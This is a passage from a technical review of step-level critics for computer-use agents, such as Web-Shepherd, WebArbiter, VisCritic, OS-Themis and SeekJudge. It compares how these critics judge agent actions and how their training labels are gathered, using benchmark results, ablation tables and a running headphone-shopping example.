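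Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the checklists from each source on a scale of 1 to 5, with the reference list for comparison. GPT-4o's own lists averaged 4.16, higher than Web-Shepherd 8B's at 3.91 and close to the 4.21 of a separate model they trained only to write checklists. Yet GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 19 points when it switched from the reference lists to its own, while Web-Shepherd's fell by 1.5. These grades are therefore a poor guide to how much a list will help a particular critic.

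Web-Shepherd was less robust on Mind2Web, where using its own checklists lowered the 8B model's trajectory accuracy by 7.5 to 17.4 points. Kim and colleagues also gave critics checklists of different quality, including some from an early model whose checklists averaged only 2.97 for quality. Better checklists led to more reliable scores, but the critic's own ability limited how much even a reference checklist could help.

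A checklist can be bad because the critic writes it before seeing much of the site. GPT-4o could see the person's route when it wrote checklists for the human demonstrations in the training data. At run time, Web-Shepherd has only the instruction and the starting address, so it has to guess what the site offers. Kim and colleagues list invented items among Web-Shepherd's three most frequent sources of error. Some checklists assumed a filter that the site lacked, and one referred to a customer reviews section that did not exist.

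An invented checklist item does not always change the agent's choice. If the shop had no filters, the item "Filter the results" would lower every action's score by about the same amount, so the ranking would stay the same. But if one action looks like a way to reach the missing filter, the critic may label the item "In Progress" and lead the agent to search for a filter that doesn't exist.

Checklists can also omit necessary steps. Every source of checklists that Kim and colleagues graded scored lower on coverage of those steps than on validity, which measures whether the items are correct and relevant. If the list lacked "Find a pair with free returns", for example, opening the returns panel would score almost nothing, and adding the $79 pair to the basket would look like the best action on its product page.

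Useful scrolling can get a low score even when the checklist is fine. Scrolling rarely completes a coarse item, so it can earn credit only if the critic predicts what will come into view. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, the agent needed to scroll down to find a save button, but the critic ranked an unhelpful click higher. The invented scores above would lead to the same mistake if the shop had a "free returns" filter further down the page.

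The remaining error on their list is misreading the current state. Web-Shepherd sometimes failed to account for the effects of earlier actions, and the agent then repeated them. *WebOperator* (2025) uses a very similar prompt with the same three labels, but also gives its judge the status of every checklist item after the previous step. This should make repeated work easier to notice, but a judge given a wrong "Yes" from the last step may keep it.

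### Are checklists just templates?

Zhang and colleagues argue that checklist critics rely on "brittle template matching". In their view, such a critic compares an action with an expected procedure, so it fails when the layout changes and gives credit to actions that only look right.

The WebArbiter team's benchmark, WebPRMBench, has 1,150 steps from four environments, each with one correct action and four wrong ones. Web-Shepherd 8B ranked the correct action first on 43.3% of steps, averaged over the environments. GPT-4o scored 60.3%, GPT-5 65.5% and the 7B version of WebArbiter 74.6%. On the WebArena steps, Web-Shepherd scored 43.9%, compared with 95.7% on WebRewardBench. Each team's model leads on the team's own benchmark, which is a reason for caution about both results.

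The results for individual environments fit the objection better than the averages do. Web-Shepherd got 73.7% on Mind2Web, the source of the websites in its training data, and beat GPT-5 there. On WorkArena, which covers business software, it got 25.5%, barely better than choosing at random. It seems to have learned things about familiar sites that don't transfer well to unfamiliar ones.

This doesn't show that the checklist is the cause. WebArbiter was trained on the same dataset, but it was also trained on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3 and with reinforcement learning, and it compares two actions side by side. A fairer comparison is a simpler model from the same paper, which Zhang and colleagues trained on the same data to name the better of two actions, with no checklist or written reasoning. It averaged 55.8%, above Web-Shepherd overall but below it on Mind2Web (60.9%). That supports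 the objection somewhat, although this model also had the advantage of comparing actions directly.

An example from GitLab, a code-hosting service, shows how a checklist can mislead. The agent has to create a milestone, which is a dated goal for a project. Milestones are under "Issues", but Web-Shepherd's checklist included the item "Locate Milestone Creation Option in Project Information". The critic labeled this item "In Progress" for a click on "Project information" and "No" for a click on "Issues". If the labels are treated as certain, the wrong click scores 0.375 and the right one 0.25.

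Coarser items would have prevented this mistake. "Open the page for creating a milestone" doesn't specify a route, so either click could earn credit if the critic knew where it led. The original item failed because it named a menu, the kind of detail Kim and colleagues wanted to keep out of their lists.

In the other example, the agent has to find a particular merge request (a proposal to add code to a project), check whether its author has replied, and respond. The page lists several merge requests, none clearly the right one, and the agent can either search or open one of them. Web-Shepherd marked two of the five checklist items, "Access Merge Request Details" and "Review Merge Request Content", as "Yes" for opening an unrelated request, so this wrong action scored 0.4. Searching was the sensible action, but it scored 0 because Web-Shepherd marked all five items "No".

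Part of the problem here was that the items were so coarse that any merge request could satisfy them. In the headphone task, an item such as "Open a product page" would have the same flaw, because the page for either the $79 or the $89 pair would satisfy it. A better item would state which object the agent needs without prescribing the route, as a key point does. An example is "Open the merge request that the 404 link refers to". The critic would still have to work out that the request on the screen is the wrong one, and more careful wording can't guarantee that.

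Fixed procedures do less harm when the work is routine. Zhang and colleagues found that checklists remained comparatively effective for managing an online shop's content, where actions tend to follow standard patterns. When they used critics to guide two agents on those tasks, Web-Shepherd matched WebArbiter with one agent and slightly outperformed it with the other.

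## How do critics judge steps without a fixed checklist?

A critic without a fixed checklist derives its criteria from the case it is judging. Some of these critics use only the current page and the proposed actions. Others also use the next screen, and some run only after the whole trajectory is complete. Most still generate a list of some kind, such as principles, milestones or subgoals, but they do so later than Web-Shepherd does, with more evidence.

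### Before the action: WebArbiter

WebArbiter, the critic that Zhang and colleagues trained, compares two proposed actions before the agent takes either. It receives the instruction, the page's accessibility tree, the earlier actions with the agent's reasoning, and the two proposed actions, each with the reasoning behind it. It then generates a short text that lists some principles for this choice, compares the actions against them, and names the better one.

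Suppose the agent is on the page for the $79 headphones and proposes either adding them to the basket or opening the returns panel. A suitable principle could be to confirm free returns before adding anything, which favors opening the panel. WebArbiter can already see the link to the panel when it writes this principle, whereas Web-Shepherd can't see it when writing its checklist. WebArbiter can still write a bad principle, but it writes new ones at the next step, while a bad checklist item stays for the whole task.

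Some principles are less specific. An illustration in the paper lists "clarity and helpfulness", "correctness of reasoning" and "task progress". Clarity describes how well the agent explains itself, so the first principle could favor a wrong click that is well explained. Zhang and colleagues make the same complaint about general-purpose models that judge actions.

They trained WebArbiter on Web-Shepherd's dataset, rearranged into pairs of one demonstrated and one rejected action. The training had two stages, whose sizes come from Zhang and colleagues' data release:

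1. Distillation: OpenAI's o3 wrote principles, a comparison and a verdict for 9,642 examples, and WebArbiter learned to reproduce them.
2. Reinforcement learning: on 18,921 other pairs, WebArbiter wrote its own text and earned +1 if the verdict matched the label and −1 if it didn't. This stage used GRPO, with a penalty for moving too far from the model that came out of distillation.

Both training stages mattered, since reinforcement learning alone gave unstable results across websites and training on reasoning without explicit principles worked notably worse. But the ±1 reward depends only on the verdict, so a comparison that misdescribes the page still earns +1 if it picks the right action. WebArbiter's written reasons are therefore not a reliable record of why it chose that action.

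WebArbiter can reject "Buy now" before the agent clicks it, but only if the agent has also proposed a better action. It has to prefer one of the two actions even when both are bad. It also has to predict what each click will do, and it gets no information that the accessibility tree leaves out, such as a product photo. Zhang and colleagues list visual input as future work.

### One step later: VisCritic

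A critic that waits for the next screen can check whether a click did what the agent intended. In *VisCritic*, Qian (2026) trained a model that compares the screenshots before and after an action. The model returns the probability that the action succeeded, a progress score between −1 and 1, and a type of result: success, no effect, wrong target, page error or timeout.

The model divides both screenshots into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers that represents its content. For patch i, it subtracts the earlier numbers from the later ones to get a difference dᵢ. It then gives more weight to patches that changed more:

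wᵢ = exp(|dᵢ| / β) / Σⱼ exp(|dⱼ| / β),

where |dᵢ| is the size of the change and β, which the model learns, controls how strongly the largest changes dominate. Finally, the model combines the weighted differences with the text of the action and the instruction.

Comparing learned representations works better than comparing pixels, because loading any page, right or wrong, changes most of the pixels. Comparing representations also catches changes that are hard to describe in words, such as a button changing color. Qian tested alternatives to VisCritic that used the same final layers. A critic based on text descriptions did worst on purely visual changes, and one based on raw pixels did worst on page-level changes. VisCritic did about equally well on both.

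If the agent clicks "Share" instead of "Order", a sharing window appears, and VisCritic can report that the agent clicked the wrong target. It can also detect a click that did nothing. But Qian says it has trouble with small changes in text, such as a counter going from "3" to "4". The "1" on the basket icon at step 8 of the headphone task is one such change. Advertisements, animations and content that loads late can also mislead the critic.

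The progress score is less informative than the success score because its training labels measure how far along a run is rather than whether a step helped. Each step in a successful run is labeled with its position as a fraction of the run's length, so step 4 of 8 gets 0.5 and step 5 gets 0.625. In the headphone run, those steps are opening the unfavorable returns panel and going back.

When the success probability falls below 0.5, the agent can retry or go back. This is useful if the agent has opened the wrong menu, but too late if it has placed an order.

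### Milestones: OS-Themis

Once the attempt is over, the critic can use all the evidence, but it has to find the part that matters. When Wan and colleagues gave a judge the decisive screenshot along with more and more screenshots from the same trajectory, its verdicts got worse. Adding meaningless images with the same number of tokens did no harm, so the problem seems to be competing evidence more than input length.

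Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Themis*, narrow the evidence down to a few milestones. They divide the work among four agents, each a language model with its own prompt:

- The Selector reads the trajectory and picks the steps at which the agent should have reached a necessary intermediate state. It writes down what each of those steps should have achieved.
- The Verifier checks each milestone against the screenshots before and after that step, and explains any failure.
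- The Reviewer looks for missing milestones and lenient criteria, and sends the list back for revision until it finds no more problems.
- The Judge reads the whole exchange and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure.

For the headphone run, the Selector might choose the filtered list at step 2, the returns panel at step 7 and the basket at step 8. The Reviewer could then flag that the "1" on the basket icon doesn't show which item is in the basket.

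Li and colleagues removed one agent at a time and tested each version on 1,409 trajectories, about half of them successful according to rule-based checks. Precision is the share of accepted trajectories that were successful, and recall is the share of successful trajectories that the critic accepted.

| Version | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four agents | 88.0% | 92.8% | 82.3% |
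| No Selector: check every step | 83.3% | 79.7% | 88.9% |
| No Verifier: assume every milestone was reached | 81.9% | 77.2% | 90.1% |
| No Reviewer | 86.9% | 85.7% | 88.4% |
| No Judge: require every milestone | 52.5% | 89.7% | 5.0% |

Checking every step produced more evidence but made verdicts worse. Li and colleagues call this evidence dilution, where many small successes hide the one failure that decides the outcome. In the headphone task, seven sensible steps could outweigh the final mistake of clicking "Buy now".

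In the last row, only 5% of successful runs passed every milestone, even though Li and colleagues define a milestone as a state that the agent must reach to complete the task. Mistakes by the Verifier probably don't explain all of this. If a run had six milestones and the Verifier judged each one correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, about half of the successful runs would still pass all six. Many of the milestones were therefore probably unnecessary, or their criteria were too strict. The Judge can disregard a failed milestone, but a step-level reward taken directly from the milestones would penalize steps in runs that succeeded.

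OS-Themis itself returns only an outcome reward. Li and colleagues leave milestone-by-milestone rewards to future work.

### Entities: StainFlow

*StainFlow* (Hao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) looks for important steps by tracking the things a task mentions. A language model first turns the instruction into a list of entities that a screenshot can confirm, each with a rule for recognizing it. For the headphone task, these might be wireless headphones, a price under $100, free returns and an item in the basket. The critic can add relevant new entities as they appear.

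At each step, every entity has a "stain concentration" s between 0 and 1. When the entity is on the screen, s equals the model's confidence that it has recognized it. When the entity is off the screen, s fades:

s_t = γ × s_{t−1}.

The decay factor γ is 0.8 for persistent entities, such as the app in use, and 0.5 for others. If the model recognizes "free returns" with a confidence of 0.96 at step 7 and the panel then closes, the concentration falls to 0.48 at step 8.

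A step becomes a candidate key step if an entity's concentration is at least 0.9 or changes by more than a set threshold. The critic then collects other steps where the same entities were prominent, however far away, and accepts the candidate only if the evidence establishes a new fact relevant to the task. Step 7 would qualify because it establishes that the $89 pair has free returns, but a later step that shows the same panel would not.

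The step reward combines both kinds of evidence:

r = 0.4 × p + 0.6 × k,

where p is the weighted average of the concentrations, and k is 1 for an accepted key step and 0 for any other. An accepted key step therefore earns at least 0.6, and any other step earns at most 0.4. An agent that does nothing useful while the right product page is open can still earn a good part of that 0.4.

The key-step check is needed because visible entities don't imply progress. When Hao and colleagues used only the concentrations as the reward, steps still averaged 0.62 in failed runs, compared with 0.85 in successful ones. With the full method, the averages were 0.41 in failed runs and 0.78 in successful ones. The entity approach is also poorly suited to instructions such as "do not buy", which the agent follows by keeping something off the screen.

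The published threshold for a change in concentration is 0, so any rise or decay counts. Taken literally, this rule makes nearly every step a candidate once an entity has appeared and disappeared, and the same rule selects the supporting steps. Hao and colleagues report that the supporting steps for a candidate usually spanned more than 10 steps, except on the web, and conclude that important evidence is often many steps away. But a threshold of 0 would produce wide spans even if the distant steps were irrelevant.

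Another of their experiments is better evidence that it helps the critic to see more distant steps. When they limited the critic to one step on either side of a candidate step, the gap between average rewards in successful and failed runs fell from 0.37 to 0.14.

### A text timeline: SeekJudge

SeekJudge, a critic by Wan and colleagues, turns the trajectory into text, which keeps most screenshots out of the final judgment. Its four agents all run on the same model. For every step, the Condense agent compares the screenshots before and after the action and describes the change in a few lines. The Ground agent identifies what the action hit, so that "click 128, 453" might become "click the returns link". The two agents' notes form a timeline.

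The Seek agent reads the timeline. If it needs more evidence, it picks one screenshot and sends a specific question to the Analyze agent, which sees only that question and that image. After at most eight rounds, the Seek agent gives the trajectory seven scores, including one for completion and one for redundancy, and assigns each step to one of nine classes. A fixed table converts the classes into step scores.

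This suits the ambiguous basket icon. The timeline might record that the agent clicked "Add to basket" and that the icon showed "1". The Seek agent could then ask what the icon showed before the click.

The timeline is the weak point because if the Condense agent leaves out a detail, the Seek agent may not ask about it. Wan and colleagues tested how much each part contributes to finding wrong steps, using F1, which combines precision and recall. Removing the questions lowered F1 from 45.7 to 38.7. With the questions already removed, removing the Condense agent lowered F1 further to 34.3, while removing the Ground agent instead raised it slightly to 40.1. These results support using the questions and the descriptions of changes, but not the separate step of identifying what each click hit.

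### Subgoals after the fact: adaptive groups

Shang and colleagues wait until the attempt is over and then divide it into groups of consecutive steps, each with its own subgoal. If an agent took a different valid route, the critic would form different groups. All of its stages use the same language model, Qwen3.6-27B:

1. It divides the trajectory into named groups, using the instruction and the agent's written responses but no screenshots.
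2. For each group, it writes down the state that the instruction calls for, the constraints to check and a sensible way to get there. The agent can still earn credit for another valid route.
3. It looks at a group's screenshots and labels all of the group's actions together, so later actions can show what an earlier one was for.
4. It labels the group as a whole, based on the action labels and summaries of the earlier groups.
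5. It reviews the labels of all the groups together. A later group may show that the agent used, repaired or abandoned an earlier result.

Every action and every group of actions gets two labels. The first indicates whether the agent carried out what it intended. The second indicates how much this contributed to the group's subgoal, for an action, or to the whole task, for a group. A fixed table converts each pair of labels into a score.

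| Contribution | Completed | Partial | Failed | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Useful, efficient | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Useful, inefficient | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Exploratory | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Redundant | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Harmful | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Milestone" here means the decisive action that completes a subgoal, or the decisive group for an important part of the task. A step's process reward is its action score multiplied by its group's score.

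The agent looking for Chrome's "Do Not Track" setting opened "Privacy guide" after its first wrong page, found nothing and went back. The critic judged going back useful and efficient. If the click also counts as completed, its action score is 0.8. But the critic lowered the group to redundant because the previous group had already shown that the setting wasn't there. A redundant group scores 0.2 unless it failed, so the step's reward is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

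Averaging the two scores with equal weights would have given a higher result, 0.5. How the scores are combined can also change which of two steps ranks higher, as two invented steps from the headphone task show. In one, the agent chooses "highest rated" to sort the results by customer rating. This completes the subgoal perfectly, but the subgoal is redundant because nobody asked for it. In the other, the agent opens the $79 pair while searching for free returns. The action is exploratory, and the search is useful but inefficient.

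| Step | Action score | Group score | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go back from "Privacy guide" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Sort by customer rating | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Open the $79 pair | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The pointless sorting scores higher than opening the $79 pair under the average, but lower under the product. With multiplication, a well-executed action can't make up for a useless subgoal. If the group score is 0, every action in the group gets 0, while the average could still be as high as 0.5.

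But the product can be too strict. A useful but inefficient action in a useful but inefficient group gets 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Shang and colleagues use a cutoff of 0.4 to separate correct steps from incorrect ones in their accuracy tests, so this step would count as incorrect even though both the action and its group are labeled useful.

### Testing the groups and the product

Shang and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time and compared the verdicts with the human labels in *CUARewardBench*, which cover 346 important actions.

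| Version | Correct steps accepted | Incorrect steps rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 87.8% | 73.9% | 81.3% |
| One group for the whole trajectory | 98.4% | 49.7% | 75.7% |
| Fixed windows of five screenshots | 97.2% | 47.2% | 73.7% |
| Screenshots also used for grouping | 85.1% | 75.2% | 80.4% |
| Action score only | 95.6% | 54.8% | 76.6% |
| Group score only | 92.2% | 51.6% | 73.3% |
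| Sum instead of product | 97.2% | 53.5% | 76.9% |

Adaptive groups mainly help the critic reject incorrect steps. With one large group or fixed windows, it accepted nearly all the correct steps but also about half of the incorrect ones. With adaptive groups, it judged about 19 more of the 346 actions correctly than with a single group. Shang and colleagues conclude that using screenshots to form the groups hurts, but that difference is only about three actions, too few to be convincing.

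The case for the product is weaker than it looks from the table. The product of two numbers between 0 and 1 is never larger than either number or their average, so a cutoff of 0.4 is harder to reach with the product. Shang and colleagues report only this cutoff. If they used it for every version, that would at least partly explain why the critic accepts more steps, both correct and incorrect, in the last three rows. A fairer comparison would use the best cutoff for each version. The grouping results don't have this problem, because those versions all use the product.

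Shang and colleagues also examined 63 steps where the critic disagreed with the human labels. The largest group of errors, 41.3%, came from gaps in the critic's knowledge of the application. For example, the critic judged that the agent should use the "Insert Comment" menu when the task needed "View Notes". Another 22.2% came from misreading the screen or the interaction. In one case, the agent had to open the latest email, but the critic treated one dated 3/1/2024 as newer than one dated 12/1/2024 and gave the wrong click an action score of 1.0. Seeing the rest of the trajectory doesn't help with either kind of error.

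### Early or late judgment

A critic that waits until the attempt is over has more evidence for judging a step, but it can no longer stop a mistaken click on "Buy now". It can only lower the step's reward, so that training discourages the same mistake in future.

VisCritic has an optional mode in which a separate model predicts the screen that each proposed action would produce, and the critic scores the predicted screens. The judgment then depends on the quality of the predictions, and Qian recommends using the real screenshots.

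Later judgment usually takes more time and computing, mainly because it requires more model calls. The adaptive-group critic needs at least three calls per group and two for the whole trajectory, or at least 17 for the five groups of the "Do Not Track" run. When Shang and colleagues made each new attempt wait for the previous one's scores, they collected 60.3 trajectories per hour instead of 92.3. Scoring in the background raised the rate to 87.9 but took just as much computing.

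Wan and colleagues reduce the wait by writing SeekJudge's timeline while the agent is still working. This cut the added time per round of interaction from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds. SeekJudge also uses smaller requests than OS-Themis. For a case with 52 images, its largest request was about 12,000 tokens, compared with 48,000 for OS-Themis.

But an early critic isn't necessarily faster. VisCritic receives more information than WebArbiter, yet adds only 66 milliseconds per step on the hardware Qian used, because it doesn't write text. WebArbiter writes out a comparison for each pair of actions it judges. Choosing among five actions takes at least four comparisons if each one eliminates an action, and the agent has to wait for the result before it can click.

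## Where does the training data for step critics come from?

A step critic needs examples of wrong actions, and recordings of people completing tasks contain almost none. The final outcome is also an unreliable guide to which steps were right, as Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *OS-Oracle*, point out. Researchers therefore get step labels in other ways:

| Source of the labels | Size of one dataset | Main cost | Typical labeling error |
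|---|---|---|---|
| A person's recorded action counts as right, and models' alternatives count as wrong | 9,473 right and 30,960 wrong actions | Recording the tasks | A valid alternative counts as wrong |
| People judge an agent's actions | About 52,000 actions | People's time for every label | Annotators misjudge unclear cases or leave them out |
| A program corrupts correct trajectories | About 310,000 actions | Little per example | A harmless change counts as wrong |
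| A stronger model judges an agent's trajectories | Trajectories for 10,905 tasks | Model calls | The critic copies the stronger model's mistakes |
| An agent continues from a step several times | Part of a set of 59,000 samples | Running and resetting the application | A bad step counts as right if the agent can recover |

### Demonstrations and rejected alternatives

Kim and colleagues trained Web-Shepherd on the WebPRM Collection, which starts from human demonstrations. They took websites from Mind2Web and dropped those that blocked automated browsing, which left 50. Annotators trained for three hours and received three or four sites each. For every site they wrote 20 tasks, recorded themselves completing them, and wrote a program to check each result. If a program rejected its own recording, the annotator had to fix it. Ten people reviewed the recordings, and the team discarded 15% of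 the data, leaving 851 tasks.

GPT-4o wrote a checklist for each task. Since 851 checklists were too few for training, it also wrote checklists for 1,000 Mind2Web instructions and for newly generated instructions, bringing the total to 3,600. At least three quarters of the checklists are for tasks outside the 851 recordings.

Kim and colleagues collected wrong actions by having several models, one of them fine-tuned on the demonstrations, propose alternatives at each recorded step. After filtering, each expert action had up to five rejected alternatives, with an average of 3.3. Pairing each rejected action with the expert action gives about 31,000 preference pairs. They report 40,000 pairs, but that is the total number of actions, right and wrong.

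As with matching recorded actions, the central flaw is that an action can differ from the expert's and still be right. A right action labeled "wrong" is a false negative, and training on it teaches the critic to reject good actions. In the headphone task, for example, opening the $89 pair to read its returns panel would be labeled wrong if the person had ticked "free returns" instead.

Kim and colleagues used rules to remove some of these cases, depending on what the person did:

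- If the person clicked a text box and the model typed into the same box, or the other way round, the model's action does not count as wrong.
- If the person clicked one element and the model clicked another, the model's action counts as wrong unless the two clicks are equivalent.
- If the person scrolled or went to an address, any other type of action counts as wrong.

The first rule deals with a common duplicate. The second still rejects opening the $89 pair, because that click isn't equivalent to ticking a filter. The third can reject a good shortcut, such as using the search box when the person scrolled to find a filter. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the filter "cannot guarantee correctness in all cases". They also checked the rejected actions in WebRewardBench by hand, so the critic's test data is probably cleaner than its training data.

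Even a modest error rate would affect many steps. If 10% of the rejected actions were valid (a hypothetical figure), the dataset would contain about 3,100 false negatives. With 3.3 rejected actions per step and independent errors, about 29% of steps would have at least one. Stronger proposing models make the problem worse because more of their alternatives are valid, so a developer repeating the procedure with a current frontier model would need a better filter.

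The rejected actions include more clicks and fewer scrolls than the demonstrated ones. A critic could learn a general preference for scrolling from this, although one of Web-Shepherd's known errors is scoring a useful scroll too low.

Training Web-Shepherd took only about 16 GPU-hours, so human labor probably cost more than compute. But each recorded action can be reused, because models can generate any number of alternatives to it without another person looking at the screen.

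### Human labels for an agent's own actions

Having people judge the agent's actions directly avoids the assumption that only one action is right. For *GUI-Shepherd*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025) collected about 52,000 of these labels to train a critic for phone agents. Half of the actions came from agents attempting whole tasks in AndroidWorld. For the other half, the agent took single steps from screens in AndroidControl, a large collection of recorded phone tasks. The full attempts show situations that arise late in a task, including those that follow a mistake, while the single steps cover more apps and layouts.

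An in-house data team supplied all the right-or-wrong labels. For each action, the annotator decided whether it helped or hindered completing the instruction, or pressed a button marked "unsure". Chen and colleagues dropped the unsure cases and balanced the rest equally between right and wrong.

GPT-4o wrote the explanations that accompany the labels. Its prompt included the expected action and an instruction to write as if it didn't know that action, so the explanations may read like reasoning from the screen when they partly justify a known answer. Adding them to the training data helped very little. When Chen and colleagues used the critic to choose among an agent's proposals on AndroidControl, the agent picked the right type of action 80.9% of the time with a critic trained on labels alone and 81.1% with one trained on labels and explanations.

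The team spot-checked the labels by hand and had experts verify 100 random samples from each source. They then trained a critic on each source's labels and used each critic to guide the same agent on AndroidWorld's 116 tasks. Without a critic, the agent completed 32.8% of them.

| Who supplied the labels | Labels that experts confirmed | Accuracy of the trained critic | Tasks the agent completed |
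|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 86% | 86.3% | 33.6% |
| GPT-4o, improved prompt | 92% | 89.7% | 34.4% |
| People | 98% | 94.9% | 36.2% |

Better labels led to a more accurate critic, which supports paying for human judgment. The effect on completed tasks is less certain, since 36.2% is only two tasks more than 34.4%. The 98% is also uncertain, because with 100 samples the true figure could plausibly be as low as 93%, and an expert who sees an existing label may be inclined to accept it. Unlike the double labeling in OSWorld-Pro, the check doesn't measure how often two annotators agree when they work independently.

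Dropping the unsure cases makes the labels cleaner but leaves gaps in the data. An annotator might struggle to classify a step like opening the $79 pair to look for its returns policy. If all such steps are dropped, the critic has no examples of exploration to learn from, even though it will have to score exploratory steps in use.

Human labels are also slow to collect. If each label takes 30 seconds, 52,000 labels take about 430 hours. A new set of apps requires new labels.

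### Corrupting correct trajectories

A program can create wrong actions much faster by damaging recordings of correct ones. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UI-Genie*, built 458,000 training samples for a phone critic from existing recordings, partly in this way. Wu and colleagues produced about 150,000 wrong actions for phones, websites and desktops and combined them with about 160,000 correct ones. Qian used a similar approach for most of the wrong examples among VisCritic's 202,000 samples. Between them, these projects use the following changes:

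- Click the wrong element. Wu and colleagues use software to find everything clickable on the screen, remove the right target, divide the screen into quarters, and take at most one wrong element from each.
- Break the sequence. The program inserts a typing action before the click that selects the text box, repeats a click that already worked, or keeps scrolling at the end of a page.
- Send the agent off course. The program finds another trajectory with a very similar screen and inserts its next step, so the agent lands on an unexpected page. Every action except "back" then counts as wrong.
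- Mix two tasks. Xiao and colleagues replace part of a trajectory with actions from another task in the same app, as if the agent had misunderstood the instruction.
- Stop early. The program cuts the trajectory off partway and adds an action that declares the task finished.
- Continue past the end. The program adds unnecessary actions after the task is complete.
- Mismatch the action and the result. Qian keeps the two screenshots and changes the action, or keeps the action and replaces the later screenshot with one from another trajectory.

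Some of these labels are unreliable. After an agent mistakenly goes to the $79 pair, going back and searching again from the box at the top of the page are both good actions. An inserted detour may not be a mistake, because another route to the goal can begin from the same screen.

Qian compared the automatically assigned error types with 500 manual annotations, and they agreed in 81.4% of cases. The disagreements show that knowing which change the program made is not enough to know what the result looks like. The share of examples with the wrong overall label may be lower than a fifth, because the error type is a finer judgment than right or wrong.

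Besides these corruptions, Xiao and colleagues had an early agent propose actions and compared them with the recordings, which reintroduces the kind of false negatives found in the WebPRM Collection. To find hard cases, they also kept actions labelled wrong that an early version of the critic had accepted. Such examples can correct real weaknesses, but the early critic may have accepted some of them because they were valid, so selecting them could concentrate the false negatives.

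Wu and colleagues added a filter. They had GPT-4o explain every label and discarded samples where its judgment conflicted with the label. For actions labeled wrong, however, they gave GPT-4o the type and cause of the error in advance. This made it unlikely to disagree, so the filter probably misses many harmless changes that were labeled wrong.

### One corrupted headphone run

The successful eight-step headphone run, for example, ends when the agent clicks "Add to basket" and the icon shows "1". A program that continues past the end might add a ninth step in which the agent opens the basket. The training example would consist of the instruction, the eight earlier steps, the current screen, and this new action, labeled "wrong".

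Opening the basket is unnecessary because the agent has already done what the user asked. It is also a step toward the checkout, and the user said not to buy. If the critic learns that an agent should stop once the task is done, it will reject unnecessary actions after the end of other tasks too.

But the "1" could be an item added earlier, and the obvious way to find out is to open the basket. The critic would also learn to reject this sensible check. An explanation written to fit the label, such as one stating that the basket icon already confirms success, would reinforce the error.

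A better version would depend on what the agent had already seen. If the screen after step 8 displayed "Wireless headphones, $89, added to basket", opening the basket would be redundant. The program would have to read the screen to detect this, so it would face much of the same problem as the critic.

### Do invented errors resemble real ones?

Wu and colleagues chose their corruptions after analyzing how agents fail, so the data covers real kinds of mistakes, such as repeating a click that already worked, scrolling at the end of a page and stopping too early. But a wrong element picked from another quarter of the screen may be easier to reject than the plausible neighboring button an agent would choose. Corruption also rarely produces mistakes of judgment, such as reading "free delivery" as "free returns" and adding the $79 pair.

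An experiment by Wu and colleagues gives some evidence that training on invented errors transfers to real ones. They trained the same 7B model twice, each time on 50,000 correct actions and 50,000 wrong ones. The wrong actions were synthetic in one run and identified by GPT-4o in the other. They tested both versions on 738 actions that an agent had proposed and people had judged, so the test included real mistakes.

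| Training data | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 66.2 |
| Wrong actions identified by GPT-4o | 55.4% | 67.3 |
| Synthetic wrong actions | 60.0% | 69.4 |

Training on the synthetic errors worked better than training on GPT-4o's labels, but it added only about 13 correct judgments out of 738 compared with no training. Supervised training on the full dataset raised accuracy to 63.1%. The model evidently learns something about real mistakes from synthetic ones, though not very efficiently.

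GPT-4o's labels lowered accuracy here, while Chen and colleagues found them 86% to 92% correct. One likely reason for the difference is that their prompt gave GPT-4o the expected action. GPT-4o judged only 62.2% of Wu and colleagues' 738 test actions correctly. The value of a strong model's labels seems to depend heavily on whether the model is given the correct answer to compare against.

The evidence from *UI-Genie* is less direct. Xiao and colleagues tested changes to the critic's inputs and design but didn't compare different corruptions. The failed trajectories in their test of outcome judgments were also mostly corrupted recordings, so a critic could score well by recognizing patterns the program leaves in them.

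After training on the 458,000 samples built from recordings, the critic judged steps with 68.2% accuracy. Three rounds of practice in a live Android environment added 59,000 samples, and accuracy rose to 79.6%. Extra training may account for part of the gain. Still, the improvement was large given that the new samples made up only 11% of the final dataset, which suggests that recordings and corruptions had left out much of what the critic needed.

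The proportion of errors is also unrealistically high. Wrong actions make up about half of the data that Chen and colleagues and Wu and colleagues used, but only about a tenth of the executed steps that people labeled for Wan and colleagues. Suppose a critic catches 80% of wrong steps and wrongly rejects 20% of right ones. If half of the steps are wrong, 80% of its rejections are correct, but if only a tenth are wrong, that falls to 31%. A critic trained on balanced data may therefore need a stricter threshold for rejecting actions in real use.

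### Distillation from stronger models

Wan and colleagues used distillation for SeekJudge because the data had to include SeekJudge's trajectory scores, its step classes and examples of useful questions to ask about the screenshots, rather than only right-or-wrong labels.

They built the data in stages:

1. A person labeled about 20 trajectories with all the scores and step classes. Wan and colleagues searched for a prompt that led a large model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to judge these trajectories in the same way.
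2. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote descriptions of the progress in about 1,000 other trajectories. The team used these to tune a second prompt, which told DeepSeek-V3.2 what to ask about the screenshots and when to stop.
3. With both prompts fixed, DeepSeek-V3.2 judged new trajectories covering 10,905 tasks on websites, desktops and phones. Gemini 3.0 Flash played SeekJudge's other three agents.
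4. The team recorded every input and output and trained a 9-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-9B, to reproduce all four roles.

People wrote the task descriptions, and none of the tasks appeared in the reward benchmarks or among OSWorld's goals. But the human judgments behind the step classes came from only about 20 trajectories. If the person who labeled them judged exploration unusually harshly, or if the 20 included no spreadsheet tasks, the prompt could carry that bias or gap into thousands of labels.

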